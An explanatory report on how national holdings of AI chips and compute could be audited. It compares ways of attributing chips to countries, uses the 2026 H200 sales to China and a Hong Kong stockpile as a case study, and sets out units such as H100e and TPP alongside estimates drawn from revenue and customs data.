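# Auditing National Holdings of AI Compute and Hardware Reserves

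## AI chips, compute and what a country can be said to hold

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic used in artificial intelligence, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Compute is the computing power that a set of these chips can supply. Governments restrict exports of AI chips, support their purchase at home and in some cases want emergency reserves of them, but no public authority can state how much compute any country holds. An audit of national holdings would supply that figure and the evidence for it, as international bodies already try to do for nuclear material, oil and grain.

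In an audit, someone independent of the holder checks a declaration, the list of what a government or company says it has, against evidence. A declaration is correct if everything on the list is really there, and complete if nothing is missing from it. These require different tests. An inspector with 10,000 serial numbers can search a building for those chips, but she won't learn whether the holder has a second building it never mentioned. Both tests also require a rule for which chips belong on the list, and that rule is fairly settled for a company's own accounts but not for a country.

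### From chip to data centre

Nvidia, the American company whose designs dominate the market, first made its graphics processing units (GPUs) to produce 3D images for video games. AI developers adopted them for training and running models because they can process large amounts of data at once, according to The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* (2026). Nvidia does not manufacture them. For most advanced designs, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the logic dies, which do the calculations. A packaging step then joins those dies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that supply data fast enough to keep the dies running.

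AI chips run inside servers. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro mount the chips, often eight to a server, alongside other companies' components. They sell the servers to data centres and to cloud providers, which rent out computing over a network. The data centre supplies the building, electricity and cooling. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) describe the largest system they knew of in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, about $7 billion of hardware and a power draw of some 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. Chips of different generations vary widely in computing power, so analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power.

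### The shortage of 2026

In 2024 and 2025 the usual obstacle to building more AI capacity was electricity. In 2026 it became a shortage of chips, as the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, documents in *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it for AI infrastructure. The supply of chips depends on a handful of factories. TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, and in November 2025 its chief executive said demand for that capacity was about three times what the company could produce. Building a new factory takes two to four years, sometimes longer.

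Memory is just as scarce. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make nearly all of it, and a gigabyte of HBM uses three to four times as many silicon wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Some memory prices rose more than 600 percent in 2025. The shortage stems partly from the period after the pandemic, when chip buyers booked the same orders twice to secure supply and manufacturers expanded to meet demand that turned out not to exist. The losses made manufacturers wary, and TSMC and the big memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as AI demand took off. CNAS also notes that renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier, when the price should have fallen. TSMC's chief executive expects supply to catch up with demand in 2027 at the soonest, and the head of SK Hynix has said the memory shortage could last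 until 2030.

When chips are scarce, their sale becomes a political question. Washington bans the export of Nvidia's most powerful chips to China on the grounds that advanced AI has military uses, and the ban also helps American AI companies stay ahead. Beijing worries about depending on American technology and wants its own chipmakers, especially Huawei, to have customers. The think tank CNAS argues that in a shortage every chip sold to China is one fewer for American and allied firms. Nvidia disputed this in December 2025, telling Reuters that licensed sales to China would not affect its supply to American customers. Later events support CNAS, at least for chips not yet made. When Chinese sales stalled in March 2026, Nvidia moved its TSMC capacity from the older H200 chip to its newest line, Vera Rubin, for which OpenAI, Google and others had placed firm orders.

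### Four ways to assign a chip to a country

Suppose a cloud company headquartered in Singapore buys a thousand Nvidia chips, installs them in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and rents them to an AI lab in Shenzhen. This example is realistic because, until late 2026, US rules restricted where a chip went but not who used it. The investor Stephen Wu told the news agency AFP that Nvidia chips could sit in Johor "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". Singapore, Malaysia, China and the United States each have some claim to count these chips, depending on how chips are attributed to countries.

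| Basis | What it records | The thousand chips in Johor |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The home country of whoever holds title | Singapore |
| Location | The territory where the hardware stands | Malaysia |
| Legal control | The states whose law can stop, move or redirect the chips | Malaysia, Singapore and, through its export rules, the United States |
| Use | The home country of whoever runs work on the chips | China, for as long as the lab rents them |

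Published figures mostly track who owns chips, because sales appear in company accounts. The best-known source is *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch attributes chips without strict legal or financial criteria, which is difficult when outside investors may own part of a data centre through a joint venture, as with some of xAI's sites, or when lenders may hold chips as collateral. Epoch counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the world's heaviest users of compute, hardly appear as owners. Most of what they use is counted under Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Google and the specialist cloud firm CoreWeave.

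Every chip is in exactly one place at a time, but records of chip locations are poor. Epoch does not try to track location. American cloud companies often build data centers abroad, so a chip's owner does not reliably indicate where it is. Nvidia's regional revenue figures are based on where its direct customers have their headquarters. Nvidia (2026) warns in its quarterly filing that the end customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere. The company booked $104 billion through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. That sum reflects invoicing and does not measure the chips in Singapore.

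Throughout the AI industry, the country where a company is based can differ from the country where the work is done. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), a University of Cambridge study, divides the making and running of AI into 137 elements, from helium to data centre capacity, and records which countries take part in each. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland supply nine of these elements, while only one takes place on Swiss soil. Vietnam shows the opposite pattern, with one element linked to its own firms and four to its territory, including the assembly and testing of chips. These counts of industrial activities do not measure how many chips either country has, but they show that a country can look strong on one basis and weak on the other. The study also cautions that neither kind of link by itself establishes government control, which matters for any audit.

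Legal control therefore needs its own column. It means the power, under a state's law, to decide where chips go or what they may do, and several states can have it over the same chip. Malaysia can regulate a data centre in Johor because it is on Malaysian territory. The United States can regulate the same data centre because its export rules still apply to the chips abroad, and it used that power much more in 2026. On 31 May the Commerce Department clarified that companies with headquarters in China or Macau need a licence wherever they operate. A further rule took effect on 19 November for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Those already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. This control lets the United States refuse permission but doesn't give it any chips to compute with.

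Use is the closest of the four to what people usually mean when they ask how much AI capability a country has today, and it is the hardest to observe. It can change by the hour, as one customer's job ends and another's begins. A customs officer or a satellite can sometimes find a chip, but the customer's name is in the cloud provider's billing system. Pilz and colleagues caution that their own country figures have the same limitation, because many of the supercomputers in their data can be used over the network and their location does not show who benefits from them.

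The sum of national totals depends on the basis for counting. If every country reported by location, the totals would sum to the world's stock, because each chip would be counted once. Totals for legal control would exceed the world's stock, because three countries would count the chips in Johor. Totals for use would fall short of it, because idle chips have no user. A government that wants to know what it could still run after a break with its suppliers should look at location and its own legal powers, since it would first lose the foreign chips that its companies rent. To estimate what a rival's laboratories can train this year, it should look at use.

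Whether a declaration is complete also depends on the basis for counting chips. A state could list every chip its companies own, omit a foreign firm's data centre on its territory, and still make a complete declaration by ownership. The same declaration would have a large omission if chips were counted by location. If an agreement asked states to declare "their" compute without specifying the basis, each could choose the one that gave the most convenient number.

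### Most national compute belongs to companies

Whatever the basis for crediting computing power to a country, the owner is usually a private firm. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the computing power in their data rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20 percent. Their dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and public machines probably get more publicity than corporate ones, so the actual public share could well be lower. Companies gained share because they spent more. The computing power of the leading company systems grew by a factor of 2.7 each year, compared with 1.9 for the leading public ones.

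Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for computing investments that governments outside the United States support or facilitate in their national interest. These made up around 15 percent of its AI sales in 2025. Despite the label, companies rather than states appear to own most of this hardware, according to Epoch.

In Epoch's data, "China" covers chips that, as far as Epoch can infer, went to companies based in mainland China through official channels: Huawei's own chips, and the Nvidia and AMD chips that the US government allowed. It does not mean that the Chinese government owns them. The category leaves out computing that Chinese firms rent abroad, and Epoch estimates smuggled chips separately.

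The Chinese state has some control over these chips. Its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, decides case by case whether a private company may buy an H200. The line between private firms and the state is also partly a matter of opinion, and that opinion can change within months. The Pentagon keeps a list of companies that it links to the Chinese military. It added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD in February 2026, withdrew them, and listed them again in June, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. An auditor who used that list to separate military-linked compute from the rest would have seen the military-linked total rise, fall and rise again within half a year, even if no chips had moved.

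### Ordered, delivered, installed, running

A chip can be counted when it is ordered, delivered, installed or running. Orders are unreliable in a shortage, because buyers have reason to ask for more than they need. Deliveries are firmer evidence, but Epoch's figures rest mainly on revenue, which Nvidia and its rivals record when the hardware reaches their immediate customer. That customer may be a server assembler, in which case the chips have yet to reach a data centre. Installation then takes weeks or months more, and an installed chip cannot run without enough electricity and cooling. Auditors can check orders against order books, deliveries against delivery notes, installation by inspecting the racks, and operation from electricity meters or system logs.

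International trade adds permits on both sides of the border, and the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China shows how much the resulting figures can differ. The United States barred the chip from China until December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let approved customers buy it. Reuters soon reported figures for Chinese demand and Nvidia's inventory, which SiliconANGLE (2025) and a Russian trade report, ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, repeated. Beijing gave its first approvals in January, according to TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026). A committee of the House of Representatives did not release the American licensing figures until late 2026, and Mathur (2026) notes in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that the records still listed the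 approved orders as "not shipped". The first sizeable deliveries came in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

| Stage | Number of chips | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders from Chinese companies | More than 2 million H200s | December 2025 | ServerNews |
| Nvidia's inventory | About 700,000, including 100,000 of a related model | December 2025 | ServerNews, SiliconANGLE |
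| US licences requested | 3.4 million, Nvidia and AMD together | December 2025 to May 2026 | Mathur |
| US licences granted | 879,868, Nvidia and AMD together | December 2025 to May 2026 | Mathur |
| Purchases approved by Beijing | More than 400,000 H200s, for three companies | January 2026 | TRT World |
| Deliveries to buyers | About 10,000 H200s each for ByteDance and Tencent | August 2026 | Tom's Hardware |

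An analyst who estimated Chinese companies' H200 holdings from orders would have counted a hundred times as many chips as the two firms had received by August. An estimate based on American licences would have been off by a factor of about forty. The numbers in the table could all be correct, since they measure different things, and a headline about chips "going to China" could be based on any of them.

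### 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports, citing two people familiar with the matter, that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026 awaiting shipment to the mainland. That is three times as many chips as Colossus had in early 2025. Washington had allowed the sales, but Beijing was letting in only small batches, with several large internet companies receiving about 10,000 chips each. An eight-chip H200 server was on offer on the mainland's unofficial market for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), roughly three times its price a year before, so weak demand was not the reason for the backlog.

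Ownership depends on who had paid for the chips, which can be estimated from Nvidia's accounts. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that the company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation, Hopper, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In the previous quarter, such shipments made up less than 1 percent of data centre revenue of $89 billion, or under $890 million, and none had shipped as late as May. Reuters had put the price at about $27,000 a chip, so the two quarters' sales amount to at most about 120,000 chips. At that price, the stockpile in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion. Chinese buyers can have owned at most a fifth of it, and in practice less, because some of the chips they had paid for were already on the mainland.

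The rest most likely still belonged to Nvidia. This is consistent with a Tom's Hardware report in August that the company was holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. The calculation is uncertain, because the price is a year old and varied with order size, and because Nvidia's China figure might not include sales to server makers outside China. An auditor would want the sales contracts, the date title passed under each, and Nvidia's inventory ledger. Epoch's ownership figures exclude unsold stock, so most of these 600,000 chips would not have been counted for any country.

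The chips were in Hong Kong, which is part of China but outside the mainland's customs border, so whether they count as being in China depends on the convention used. Epoch uses "China" to refer to mainland purchases. American officials count the mainland and Hong Kong together. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, did so when he told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported at the time in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. By the American convention, 600,000 chips were in China in November, plus any that had entered the mainland, while a mainland-only count would include none of the stored chips.

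Either several hundred thousand chips arrived in the four months after Kessler spoke, or he counted only deliveries to licensed buyers and left out chips that Nvidia still owned, or one of the reports is wrong. So far, the only public sources for the figure of 600,000 are two unnamed people. Records should exist, because American rules required independent testing and payment of a 25 percent tariff as the chips passed through the United States. To settle the question, an auditor would need those test and tariff records, Hong Kong's import entries, and a count of serial numbers in the warehouses.

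Legal control of the chips was so divided that nobody could do much with them. The United States decided which Chinese companies could buy them and on what terms. Beijing decided whether they could enter the mainland. Its regulators had told companies they could ship processors to Hong Kong and use them there, The Standard (2026) reported in August, citing the Financial Times. Nvidia also had a say. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced without giving a reason that it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. To name one controlling state, an auditor would need the text of each licence, to see whether its conditions still bound the buyer after delivery, and Beijing's unpublished instructions to the companies. It is probably sensible to record both states as having a veto.

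Chips in storage do no work, so counted by use, the stock belonged to no country. That could change if the chips were installed in Hong Kong, because engineers on the mainland can reach computers there over cross-border network links, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. The chips would then count for mainland companies by use, while their location stayed the same. The obstacle is electricity. At Colossus's rate of consumption, 600,000 chips would draw about 900 megawatts, and Tom's Hardware reports that Hong Kong cannot power the chips Beijing wants kept there.

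An auditor would have to check the meters and customer accounts of the data centres that received the chips, because the name on the export licence may not be enough. New Matrix, a company that Washington approved to buy H200 chips, gave its address as a building in an industrial park outside Beijing. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* reports that when The New York Times visited, the building was empty and the park's management had no record of the company.

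## How unlike chips are added up

The chips in storage in Hong Kong were all H200s, so a simple count described that stockpile well. But a country's holding mixes models bought over several years, and the newest are many times as powerful as the oldest. Counts can mislead even over a few months. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it produces for Google, at roughly 800,000 in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the quarter before. Their combined computing power grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents (H100e), because the newer chips were more powerful.

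A buyer can also own many chips but have little computing power. Nvidia's B30A, a chip the company hoped to sell to China, would reportedly offer half the performance of its B300 at half the price, according to *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) from the Washington think tank IFP. A country with two B30As for every B300 in a rival's stock would own twice as many chips but have the same computing power.

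### H100e, TPP and megawatts

An AI chip spends most of its time multiplying numbers and adding the results. Each number takes up 16, 8 or 4 bits of memory, depending on how precise it has to be, and a chip can process more of the shorter ones each second. Any measure of speed therefore has to be given with its number format.

Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed. To convert a stock into H100e, it divides the chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. "Dense" means that the chip carries out every multiplication, whereas some advertised speeds assume that it can skip multiplications by zero. The H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, according to *Chip Specifications*, a table from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many, so a million of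 them count as about 2.3 million H100e. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch uses its 16-bit speed.

US export rules use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), with this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions a second, that all the processors on the chip could perform together in theory. One such operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula doubles the figure because data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually just the speed on the data sheet. The rules take the dense speed and, if different bit lengths give different results, the highest result. For an H100 the sums are:

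- at 16 bits, 989 × 16 = 15,824
- at 8 bits, 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

For most Nvidia chips up to 2024, H100e and TPP give the same ratios, because halving the bit length doubles the speed. The B300 is an exception. At 8 bits it can perform about 5,000 trillion operations a second, which makes it 2.5 H100e. At 4 bits it can perform about 15,000 trillion, which gives it a TPP of 60,000, or 3.8 times an H100's. A stock of B300s is therefore about 50% larger when measured in TPP than in H100e.

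Analysts sometimes propose measuring national totals in plain operations per second. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes measuring a nation's power in AI partly in zettaFLOPS. One zettaFLOPS is a billion trillion operations per second, which takes about 505,000 H100s at 8-bit precision or about a million at 16-bit. Two countries using different formats could therefore report the same total even if one had twice as much hardware as the other.

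Electric power is the remaining common unit. Epoch adds up the chips' thermal design power, roughly the most that each can draw continuously, and estimates that a whole data centre draws about twice that total once servers, networks and cooling are included. An H100 has a design power of 700 watts. The whole site at xAI's Colossus drew about 1,500 watts per chip, which fits Epoch's rule of thumb. Design power is only a rating, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis prefers to measure each chip's draw under load, as its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* explains.

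Megawatts are a useful measure because utilities meter them, but they understate growth in compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centre power tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its compute grew about fourfold each year. Over the two years, power grew ninefold and compute about sixteenfold.

### Adding up a mixed stock

Suppose a country declares 35,000 Nvidia chips: 20,000 A100s (a 2020 model), 10,000 H200s and 5,000 B200s. The A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second on 400 watts. The H200 matches the H100 in speed and power. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200 at 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which is 4,500 trillion at 8 bits. The B200's design power is 1,000 watts.

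| Model | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e | TPP per chip | Total TPP | Chip power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 20,000 | 0.32 | 6,300 | 4,992 | 100 million | 8 MW |
| H200 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 15,832 | 158 million | 7 MW |
| B200 | 5,000 | 2.27 | 11,400 | 36,000 | 180 million | 5 MW |
| Total | 35,000 | | 27,700 | | 438 million | 20 MW |

The whole site would need about 40 megawatts. The A100s are 57 percent of the chips and use 40 percent of the power but supply 23 percent of the compute. The B200s, one chip in seven, supply 41 percent of the compute.

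The same arithmetic converts the limit in the US rule of November 2026 on data centres that serve Chinese companies into a number of chips. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million TPP. At 15,832 TPP each, that is about 760 H100s, which would need roughly a megawatt with their cooling. The limit also equals 333 B200s, 200 B300s or about 2,400 A100s. The thousand chips in Johor that a laboratory in Shenzhen rents would exceed it if they were H100s, at 15.8 million TPP in total, but not if they were A100s, at 5 million, so an official would need to know the type of chip as well as the number to tell whether the rule applied.

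### Where one total misleads

H100e and TPP measure only arithmetic. A chip generating text must also keep reading the model and the conversation so far from its memory, and if the memory is slow, the arithmetic units sit idle. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which it reads at 3.35 terabytes a second. The H200 has 141 gigabytes, which it reads at 4.8 terabytes a second, yet both chips count as exactly one H100e each. Epoch AI groups the two together in its sales data, partly because it has no separate figures for them, so its totals do not show how many of each were sold.

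Nvidia used this gap to design a chip for China, the H20, which IFP describes as downgraded specifically to comply with US export thresholds. The thresholds in force at the time limited arithmetic speed, so Nvidia cut the H20's to 15 percent of an H100's. But the H20 has more memory than an H100, at 96 gigabytes, and reads it faster, at 4 terabytes a second. A declaration in H100e would therefore greatly understate how useful a warehouse of H20s is for running models.

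Large models don't fit on one chip, so the connections between chips matter too. H100s and H200s come in groups of eight, within which each chip exchanges data at 450 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer NVL72 rack joins 72 chips at twice that speed. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* shows the effect on Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters. When each user received 107 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, a GB300, which is a B300 in such a rack, produced 11,814 tokens a second and an H200 produced 70. The ratio is 169, although the chips' 8-bit speeds differ by a factor of only about 2.5. The model's size probably explains much of the gap. Even at 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, and eight H200s have only 1.1 terabytes of memory in total, so the work must cross slower links between servers. The ratio applies to one model at one speed,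 so an audit can't use it as a general exchange rate between the chips.

A chip's useful capacity also depends on its software. AMD's MI355X has specifications competitive with the B200's and is slightly ahead of it in some tests, according to *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026). Operators of large models now combine several techniques, such as processing prompts and generating answers on separate chips, spreading parts of the model across many chips, and using 4-bit numbers. AMD's software handled these techniques well one at a time but badly together, and the B200 performed decisively better when all of them were in use. Those tests date from early 2026. A software update could quickly raise the useful capacity of every MI355X in a country without changing the country's declared total in any unit based on data sheets.

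For national comparisons, the most important gap between rated and real performance is in Huawei's chips, China's main domestic alternative to Nvidia's. Huawei's Ascend 910C is rated at about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, four-fifths of the H100's figure. Press reports in early 2025 said researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had found that it reached about 60 percent of an H100's performance when running models. On those numbers, 100,000 of the chips would be worth 80,000 H100s by rating and 60,000 in practice. The 60 percent figure is a single reported result for one kind of work, and Huawei has had time to improve its software since.

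All chips, including Nvidia's, fall short of their peak speed, so comparing rated speeds misleads only if some chips fall further short than others. The shortfall for Huawei's chips could well differ between training a model and running one, so an auditor would do better to run the same test program on a sample of each type of chip than to discount rated speeds by a fixed percentage. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. If that figure is based on rated speeds, the difference in useful work is probably larger.

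Ratings are also less reliable for older chips. The A100 doesn't support 8-bit floating point, the format developers now use to train some large models, so its 8-bit rating is for whole-number arithmetic. Chips also fail over time, and a total based on purchases will include those that no longer work.

A country may also lack the sites to run all its working chips. Clancy and Naugle note that newer AI systems need liquid cooling and far more electricity than older ones, and that existing cabinets and data centres may not support them. A country with 20,000 B200s and only one suitable site, of 10 megawatts, could run about 5,000 of them. It would declare 45,500 H100e but could use only about 11,400.

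### An index for AI agents

In November 2026, Epoch published the Inference Performance Index, an alternative to arithmetic units, which Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that an alternative is needed because performance in running models can improve much more than raw speed suggests. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) had already modelled the cost and speed of running models from arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and delays together, and the index applies the same broad idea to comparing chips.

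The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when the users are AI agents, programs that work through long tasks on their own. An agent's record of its work grows with every step, and the chips can keep most of it in a cache instead of processing it again. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of the research, the index assumes that each request comes with 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. The new tokens need little arithmetic, but the chip must store the long record and read it repeatedly. A chip's score therefore depends on the size and speed of its memory, its links to other chips and its support for short number formats, as well as its arithmetic speed. A GB300 scores eight times as high as an H200.

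Li then applied the index to all the AI chips sold so far, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times, while peak 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. The 90 percent range for the 4.6 figure is 4.2 to 5.1, which covers uncertainty about how many chips of each kind vendors shipped. A different workload could give a result outside that range.

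Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. By mid-2026 these chips had half of the world's peak computing power and about 73 percent of its capacity for agents, so they contributed 2.7 times as much agent capacity per unit of peak power as other chips did.

The index is calculated from hardware specifications and leaves out software. When Epoch checked it against Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. The conversion rate between the index and H100e will also keep changing. Epoch expects agent capacity per chip to increase about 2.2 times from the GB300 to Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, compared with eight times from the H200 to the GB300.

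### Which unit for which question

| Audit question | Unit | What to record with it |
|---|---|---|
| Is a stock above a legal limit? | TPP | The data-sheet speed at each bit length |
| How much raw computing power does one country have compared with another? | H100e | Memory, links and tested performance |
| How many AI agents could a country run? | Inference Performance Index | The assumed workload and test results |
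| Could all the chips run at once? | Megawatts | The site's power supply and type of cooling |
| Are the declared chips really there? | Number of chips of each model | Serial numbers |

A declaration can serve all of these purposes if it lists how many chips of each model the holder has, but not if it gives only a total, because nobody can work out from a total which chips the holder has. Two countries might each declare 10,000 H100e, one with 10,000 H200s and the other with 4,000 GB300s. By Epoch's index, the country with GB300s could run 3.2 times as many agents. A total can also stay the same when the stock changes. The country with 35,000 chips could scrap its 20,000 A100s, buy 2,800 B200s and declare the same H100e as before.

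The list also lets an inspector check the declaration by counting the chips of each model, which she could not do with only a total in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch's production data could serve as a template, since they give the number of units, the H100e and the design power for each model. A national declaration would also need the memory version, where the chips are, and whether they are installed and have power. Anyone could then recalculate the totals when a better index appears, without the country having to declare its chips again.

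## Estimating a country's stock from outside

No government publishes a list of its country's AI compute holdings, so researchers estimate them from satellite images and from company and customs records kept for other purposes. Most of the public figures come from Epoch AI, and other institutions build on them. For example, Federal Reserve staff used Epoch's data to chart the growth of AI computing clusters (Federal Reserve, 2026). Two estimates that agree may therefore share a source, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that either is correct.

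### From revenue to owners

Chip companies rarely say how many AI chips they sell, but they do report revenue. AMD disclosed $390 million in 2025 sales of the MI308X, its chip for the Chinese market. Epoch AI puts the average price at $12,000, which gives 32,500 chips. But Nvidia's revenue covers many models at different prices, so Epoch AI first has to divide it among them. It also estimates sales for Google, Amazon, Huawei and the Chinese designer Cambricon, all of which disclose less than Nvidia.

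Assigning the chips to owners is harder. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue, but not how much each bought. To estimate Microsoft's share, Epoch AI starts with financial analysts' estimates that the company accounted for about 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data centre products brought in 88 percent of that total. Microsoft presumably bought none of the other products, such as gaming cards, so its share of data centre revenue was about 21 percent.

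Its share of the chips was slightly larger, because big customers pay less for each one. If *d* is their discount and *h* their share of the market, a dollar buys them more chips than average by a factor of

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With *h* at about a half and *d* between 5 and 10 percent, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06.

Customers' own accounts can be used to check the analysts' estimates. If Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at the analysts' 11 percent, Nvidia would have received a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in 2025 than in 2024. That is implausible because Meta relies mainly on Nvidia for AI computing and was rapidly expanding its AI spending, so Epoch raised Meta's share to about 13 percent.

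Epoch handles the remaining uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, calculates every owner's stock, and repeats this thousands of times. The median result is the estimate, and the range that contains 90 percent of the results is the interval.

The interval is narrowest for owners that disclose a lot. CoreWeave, a listed company that does little except rent out AI computing, reported 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts at the end of 2024. The chips it added that year averaged 1,472 watts each, including the rest of the server equipment. For 2025 it reported only megawatts, so Epoch used its power figures to convert them to a chip count. The estimate for the end of 2025 is 852,000 H100e, with an interval of 811,000 to 866,000. At ordinary rental prices, the chips Epoch counts as running would have earned CoreWeave about $4.9 billion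 in 2025, and the company earned $5.1 billion.

These estimates give a fairly firm figure for the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. CoreWeave and xAI, also American, together owned about another 1.4 million H100e, out of a world total of about 20 million. American companies therefore owned more than three-quarters of the total, though some of their chips were in other countries.

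The same work produces no national figure for most other countries. Epoch AI leaves roughly a quarter of all Nvidia computing power in a category called "Other", for which it has no full breakdown. This category probably includes most of the hardware that Nvidia calls sovereign AI. Nvidia says its sovereign AI customers are mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom, but it does not publish how much each country bought.

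### The chips that Epoch counted twice

The "Other" category is a remainder, so every chip attributed to a named owner must be subtracted from it. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) reported that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips. It had counted them under both Oracle and "Other", which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5 percent.

An error of a million H100e, or 5 percent, is tolerable in a world total, but it is more than most countries have. It is also two and a half times Epoch's estimate of all the Nvidia computing power that China bought through official channels from 2022 to 2025. If someone had assigned the contents of "Other" to France or Singapore, the error would have been much larger than the country's real holding. The simulation did not guard against this error because every draw contained it. A better safeguard is to add up all the owners'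 chips and compare the sum with total sales. Epoch's two totals agreed after the correction.

Two weeks later Epoch AI added smuggled chips to the ownership data, which creates the same risk of double counting because Nvidia had already recorded the sale of each chip. Epoch assumes that none of them had been credited to CoreWeave, xAI or the five largest buyers, so their original buyers would be in "Other". A national audit would face this problem on a larger scale if one government declared the chips its companies own and another declared the chips on its territory.

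### From customs records

Trade statistics record where chips go, regardless of who owns them. A country's stock should equal what it imported plus what it made, minus what it exported. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched its AI Chip Imports explorer, which combines customs records worldwide with data on domestic production. According to Epoch, 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries combined, including Malaysia, where Chinese companies rent a lot of computing power.

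The American figure is close to the 71 percent that five companies own, but the two are largely unrelated because the customs share counts chips by location, not ownership.

Customs data record goods and their value in detail but reveal little about AI. The closest code for processors, 854231, also covers those in phones, cars and household appliances. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, from the trade-data platform OEC, puts world imports under this code at $304 billion in 2023. The largest importers were Hong Kong, China, Singapore and South Korea, while the United States took a proportionally smaller share. Using these imports to rank countries by AI compute would almost reverse Epoch's ranking. Most AI chips cross borders inside finished servers, which customs offices record as computers. An analyst has to separate AI servers from ordinary ones, usually by price, and then guess how much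 of that price paid for the chips. Memory prices rose steeply in 2025, so a shipment could be worth more without containing more compute.

Hong Kong imports a great many chips and re-exports many of them, so an analyst who missed the re-exports would count those chips both in Hong Kong and in the country that received them.

Customs data can be cross-checked because the exporting and importing countries both record the same shipment. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. She considers the gap consistent with smuggling. Such gaps can also have innocent causes. Importers usually record the country where goods were made, and exporters the place they expect the goods to go. If a server is assembled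 in Malaysia and sold through Singapore, China could therefore record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Import values also include freight, but that could not explain a sixfold difference.

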